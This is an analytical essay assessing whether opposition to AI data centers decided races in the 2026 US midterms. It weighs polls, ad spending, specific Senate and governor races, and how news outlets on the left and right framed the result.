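Ohio is the most likely place for data centers to have decided a major race. Supporters of Brown spent millions of dollars on ads linking Husted to data centers. In one ad, they said that Husted, who had courted the industry as lieutenant governor, gave away $2.5 billion to corporations and billionaires. According to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, the National Republican Senatorial Committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in an August memo and warned AI companies that his defeat could make politicians elsewhere less supportive. The committee wanted those companies to improve their messaging, so it had some reason to emphasize the danger.

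By ABC's count, with nearly all votes reported, Brown won by 2,301,042 votes to 2,077,748, a lead of about 223,000. For data centers to have decided the race by changing people's choice, they must have moved about 112,000 voters from Husted to Brown, or 2.4 percent of everyone who voted. A shift that small is possible after months of advertising. The people who switched would not have to be the 3 percent who called data centers their top issue, because a voter torn between two candidates can switch over a less important issue. But the national political environment could have moved as many voters on its own. The Voter Poll's finding that opponents of data centers in Ohio backed Brown is consistent with both explanations.

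#### South Carolina and Texas

In South Carolina, Andrews ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline". Newsweek reports that Graham had taken $4.5 million from the AI industry, and that the ads portrayed her as Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in reducing living costs. This message combined Trump, money in politics, prices and data centers, so if it worked, any of the four could have been the reason. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption" and that data centers involved both.

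Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals in Texas and called the state the "wild west of data centers". By August, Abbott was also trying to restrict them in rural areas and remove their tax incentives, although he had once called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Voters were therefore choosing between two critics of data centers, though Abbott had become one much more recently. Abbott lost. His change of position may have come too late, or it may have saved him some votes in a race he lost for other reasons.

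PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. That win is weak evidence for any one cause, because the year had many surprise results.

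Abbott's and Shapiro's changes of position show that experienced politicians took the issue seriously. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, interpreted them that way but said he had not seen either governor's internal polling.

#### Republican primaries

The effect of data centers on votes is easier to isolate in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for an open House seat after running ads that promised to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. In Georgia, Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones lost a Republican runoff for governor in June after opponents attacked him in six ads that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

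These two results are good evidence that attacking data centers was safe in a Republican primary, but weaker evidence that it won votes. The Georgia ads used data centers to accuse Jones of corruption, and the winner, Rick Jackson, was a billionaire, so the corruption charge or Jackson's money could also explain the result.

### Advertising

From January until August, the two parties spent about equally on ads that mentioned data centers. An NPR analysis published by MPR News found just over $22 million in spending in support of Republicans and more than $21 million for Democrats in races for governor, House and Senate. Most of the ads argued that data centers got too many tax breaks and raised electricity bills.

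Democrats then pulled far ahead in spending on data center ads. Climate Power's November memo cites totals from the political ad tracking firm AdImpact of $234 million for Democrats and $71 million for Republicans across 137 races. If the August and November counts are comparable, about nine-tenths of the Democratic spending came after August. The timing fits Hart's finding that Democrats had no advantage on the issue in August and a large one by November. Newsweek gives a lower Democratic figure, $140 million, probably because it counted only ads that opposed data centers, while the AdImpact total includes any ad that mentioned them.

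It is doubtful that the money won votes. *Reason* reported that, shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. *Reason* also cited a finding that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Its only source was a post on X, so the finding deserves little weight until someone publishes the method.

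Reason magazine suggested that so many Republicans had also turned against data centers that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. A simpler possibility is that campaigns buy ads where the race is close. NPR found the ads concentrated in states with competitive races, such as Wisconsin and Michigan. A Democrat in a safe seat might win 70 percent of the vote without advertising on data centers, while one in a swing district might win 51 percent after spending heavily on such ads, simply because the swing district has fewer Democratic voters.

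A fair comparison would measure each candidate's result against the one expected from the district's past results, the national swing and total spending. If Democrats who advertised on data centers still did worse, that would be evidence against the message. The post's finding might already account for these factors, but Reason doesn't say so.

### Newsweek's count of defeated "boosters"

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election, or 87 percent, were "boosters" on its AI Policy Scorecard. It also reported that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent figure may include Graham, whom Newsweek mentions next as a major recipient of AI money.

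The House count does not show whether boosters lost more often than other House Republicans, because Newsweek did not publish the share of boosters among all House Republicans who were running again. If that share was 87 percent, boosters lost no more often than anyone else. The table shows how much the answer depends on this share. The last column gives the probability that 13 or more of 15 losers would be boosters if being one made no difference.

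| Boosters among all House Republicans running | Expected boosters among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
| 87% | 13 | 69% |

A result of 13 of 15 would be very unlikely by chance if only half of House Republicans were boosters, but unremarkable if 80 percent were. The Republican average of 3.64 on data centers suggests that boosters may well have been a large majority, but it doesn't show how many there were, and the count of 13 seems to be based on scores for AI policy as a whole.

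The 13 included Brian Fitzpatrick and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania, Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey and Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin. They are best compared with Republicans who survived in equally competitive districts. The share of boosters in the whole House Republican conference is a less useful comparison, because most House Republicans were never in danger of losing. If Republicans from competitive districts tend to be friendlier to the technology industry than those from safe ones, boosters would lose more often for reasons unrelated to data centers. If boosters were much less common among the survivors than among the losers, Newsweek's count would be some of the better evidence that Republicans lost seats because they supported the industry.

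## How news outlets described the result, including the Daily Caller News Foundation

Within hours of the polls closing, news outlets were attributing the Democratic victory partly to data centers. TIME published its account shortly after 8 a.m. Eastern time on November 4, two days before CBS News reported how opponents of data centers had voted.

The Daily Caller News Foundation is a nonprofit news organization tied to the Daily Caller, a conservative website, and it lets other outlets republish its articles for free. Searches found no article in which it cited CNN's 76 percent and called fear of AI a winning issue for Democrats, nor any reprint or description of one. The content of any such article, including whom it quoted and whether it mentioned Republican opposition, is therefore unknown. Other outlets made similar arguments, and any argument from "76 percent opposed a local data center"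 to "fear of AI won votes for Democrats" requires the same three steps.

### What the main accounts claimed

Four days before the election, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats were uniting around criticism of AI. Their main evidence was Upswing's analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 Democratic politicians who might run for president in 2028. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

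Those counts cover technology in general, including phone bans in schools, and Upswing produced them for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of the industry. They are decent evidence that ambitious Democrats thought technology was worth talking about, but not that voters agreed. Mills and Curi wrote that any effect on elections remained to be seen.

After the vote, several outlets were more confident. In TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win, while groups that favored faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins. In The Intercept's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) described voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs" through candidates and ballot measures.

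Talking Points Memo republished an article from The Conversation with a headline stronger than its text supported. The headline was that the backlash "helped Democrats win", but the four survey researchers who wrote the article said only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses. Their August survey measured opposition to data centers and could not have measured votes in November.

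Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title even though its author favors data centers and had no obvious wish to reach it. But just below the headline, the magazine wrote that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue for them. This majority was the 56 percent in the Voter Poll, most of whom called AI and data centers a major factor rather than a crucial one. The article also cited a *New York Post* report that the issue was working poorly in campaign messages, which is some of the better evidence against the headline.

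On November 4, Newsweek counted the AI industry among the election's big losers. Nine days later, its AI editor, Adam Mills, reported on a panel discussion under the headline "AI barely drove votes". His best evidence was a Cygnal poll in which AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes. The two articles are compatible, since an industry can lose dozens of local votes without changing many people's choice of candidate.

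Two other writers did not attribute the results to data centers alone. Garofalo, who works for an advocacy group critical of large companies, argued that the data center revolt "foretold" the results, but began by writing that "no one thing decides an election". Lundry called 2026 an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. His description fits the polling better than "AI election" because the cost of living mattered to far more voters.

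### From opposing a building to fearing AI

The Voter Poll asked voters about a data center in their community. To show that opponents feared AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people about AI too and compare opponents' answers with everyone else's. Asking about a warehouse or factory of the same size would also help show how much of the objection was to AI and how much to large industrial buildings.

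A different survey suggests that the two attitudes overlap only partly. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports how voters described their feelings about AI in their own words:

| Feeling about AI | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Innovative or helpful | 14% |
| A bad idea | 14% |
| Cautious | 12% |
| Afraid, or dangerous | 10% |
| Mixed feelings | 9% |
| Excited | 7% |
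| Curious or interested | 7% |
| Threat to jobs | 5% |
| General confusion | 4% |
| Potential for abuse | 3% |
| Needs more research | 2% |
| Privacy and regulation | 2% |
| Science-fiction fears | 1% |
| Preventing data centers | 1% |

The share who were afraid or called AI dangerous had fallen from 16 percent in 2023, and hardly anyone mentioned data centers. All the answers that might count as worried, including "cautious", add up to 48 percent. If the Voter Poll's respondents felt the same way, at least 28 percent of voters (76 − 48) opposed a local data center without expressing any worry about AI. This figure is rough because the surveys took place at different times, and someone who called AI innovative may also have had fears they didn't mention.

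The reasons people gave for opposing data centers were often about the facilities themselves rather than AI. In the August survey described in Talking Points Memo, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise. Both complaints could apply to a data center that isn't used for AI. In TrueDot's survey, too, fewer people named harms from AI than named electricity bills.

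Some of the ballot measures in the coverage had little to do with AI. The Conversation included a Kansas ban on certain large battery storage systems as an example of voters limiting data centers, but a person could support that ban out of worry about battery fires. It also described the measures as stretching "from California to Kansas to North Dakota", although Harwood, North Dakota, was the one place where the side seeking restrictions lost.

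Some evidence suggests that AI matters too. Data centers were the least popular of 10 kinds of local development in ITIF's survey, so people were not simply against construction. AI could explain that, but so could the electricity and water that data centers use. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, told the Newsweek panel that voters weren't angry about anything very specific that AI had done. "They were mad that they felt like the world was spinning faster," he said, and that it was less and less in their control. Nathaniel Persily, on the same panel, traced the frustration to an older distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms, and said AI executives' warnings about job losses had reinforced that distrust. If Mamo and Persily are right, AI contributed to many people's opposition to local data centers, but their frustration was broader than a fear of AI.

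### From fear to a vote

Most people fear many things that don't affect how they vote. To show that fear of AI affected votes, pollsters would need to ask people to choose between AI, listed on its own, and other issues. Ideally, they would ask the same people before and after the campaign.

The Voter Poll asked about AI and data centers together, so the 56 percent figure does not show which of the two mattered to voters. Cygnal asked about AI, and only 1 percent said it drove their vote. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, had expected something like this. Before the election, he argued in Lumetta's RealClearPolitics article, *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, that people do not vote on data centers as such. Buchanan is a Republican pollster and may have wanted to play down an issue that was hurting his party, but other pollsters also found that very few people considered data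 centers their top issue.

Edwards-Levy's finding that Democratic voters were split over issues supports the same conclusion. AI may have mattered a lot to some of them without explaining the victory as a whole.

### From a vote to a Democratic gain

Someone who votes based on AI could vote for either party. Democrats gained from the issue only if it won them more votes than it lost them, and if the voters it won would otherwise have voted Republican or stayed home.

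Polls in September disagreed about which party voters trusted more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, and that AI was the only issue in the poll with an encouraging result for them. Less than a week later, Mills and Curi reported that a YouGov survey of nearly 1,500 voters found that likely voters trusted Democrats more. The parties were probably close to even, and small differences in wording or sampling probably explain the disagreement better than a reversal of opinion within a few days.

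After the election, NJTODAY.NEWS reported Hart Research's finding of a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers, which applied only to battleground districts. A party could have a big lead on data centers and be roughly level on AI, so treating them as one issue can make the Democrats' position on AI look much stronger than it was.

In some races, the Republican candidate attacked data centers. Axios noted that in Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally, was on the same side of the issue as Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who had run in the Democratic primary. A Wisconsin voter who cared only about stopping data centers could reasonably have voted for Tiffany.

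Some reports describe voters who switched to Democrats. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, wrote before the election that lifelong conservatives in one Texas community were reportedly voting for Democrats who opposed data centers. If so, the issue can move voters to Democrats, but the size of the overall effect depends on how many switched and how many went the other way.

The backlash quite likely "helped" Democrats, in the sense that it brought them more votes than it lost them. The claim that it won them the national House vote is far stronger. Democrats led by about 10 points, and each voter who switches parties changes the lead by two votes, so about 5 percent of all voters, or about one in 15 data center opponents, would have had to switch from Republicans to Democrats over data centers. No published evidence shows a shift that large. Even if all of Cygnal's 1 percent had switched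 to Democrats because of AI, the lead would still have been about eight points without those switches.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning explanations

Outlets on the left and right agreed that voters had turned against data centers, but often emphasized different reasons. Outlets on the left usually faulted the companies. The Intercept called data centers "water-sucking" and "heat-spewing", and in The New Republic, Aronoff blamed the "noisy, polluting hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud computing companies. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) covered the same ballot measures for Fox Business and stressed electricity costs, land use and local control.

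The division was imperfect because several conservative writers were also hostile to the technology industry. A column in The Blaze, apparently from late 2025, criticized Republican leaders for trying to bar states for 10 years from regulating AI and the location of data centers. It urged Republicans to "correct course" instead of "ceding the issue to the left". In August 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) called data centers "quite literally the worst" and criticized their "unchecked rollout", citing an executive order by Trump. Kyrylenko (2026) warned explicitly of the political risk in *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them*, published in The New American, a magazine linked to the right-wing John Birch Society. She wrote that Trump thought data centers had a "public relations" problem.

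These writers wanted the Republican Party to change its policy, which gave them a motive to warn that Republicans would lose votes over data centers. Democrats and environmental groups also had reason to make this argument, because they wanted credit for the victory and support for regulation. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and most of them relied on the same few polls and election results.

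#### What they reported about Republican voters

Accounts that described Republican opinion gave quite different impressions of it, mainly because they relied on different surveys.

| Account | What it reported about Republicans | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, July | 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles | POLITICO survey |
| Washington Examiner, August | "Broad agreement across the political spectrum" | Gallup |
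| MPR News, September | Half opposed one in their community | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Lumetta, before the election | 54% opposed | Figures match Annenberg's |
| Mills and Curi, October | The party's base was concerned about AI; no figure on data centers | None given |
| CBS News, November | Most opposed one in their community | Voter Poll |
| Talking Points Memo, November | 52% opposed | The authors' August survey |

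Readers of the July article would have concluded that most Trump voters did not object to a nearby data center, while readers of CBS News would have concluded that most did. Both outlets reported their surveys accurately, but POLITICO's survey gave respondents the option of taking neither side.

Reporting the Republican figure also affects how readers interpret the Democratic victory. Because many Republicans opposed data centers too, the backlash could have won Democrats some Republican votes as well as energizing their own voters. But most of those Republicans voted for their own party anyway, so their opposition is not by itself evidence that Democrats gained anything.

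### Whether Democrats exploited fear

Other conservatives accused Democrats of stirring up the opposition. The title of Taft's September column for PJ Media, *Here's the Big Reason Why Data Center Derangement Syndrome Has Just Taken* (2026), adapted "Trump derangement syndrome", a phrase Trump's supporters use for criticism they consider irrational. Fox News' *3 things Democrats don’t want you to know about AI* (2026) credited data centers with reviving small towns such as Ellendale, North Dakota, through jobs, tax revenue and lower electricity bills.

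Part of this charge is that the fears are unfounded. What happened to bills in Ellendale may not happen elsewhere. A large new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs of the power grid, or raise them if the utility has to build new plants and lines to serve it. Residents can reasonably ask which will happen in their town.

The timing is evidence against the other part of the claim, that Democrats created the fears. Gallup found in March, before most of the advertising, that a majority of Republicans opposed local data centers. Mentions of data centers in campaign ads rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August, according to the NPR analysis that MPR News published. Republicans were also responsible for 67 of the 194 ads in that analysis, about a third.

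Conservative outlets had themselves described the concern as arising locally. In July, Rosen (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner's magazine article *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* that data centers had made rural residents of red states and some Republican politicians uneasy. Democratic messaging is unlikely to have caused this unease, because most of those residents have little trust in Democrats.

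Democratic politicians may still have strengthened existing worries, since opposition in POLITICO's surveys rose fastest among people who voted for Harris in 2024. If they caused much of that increase, they mostly persuaded people who had already voted for their party, which might have raised Democratic turnout but would have won over few Republicans.
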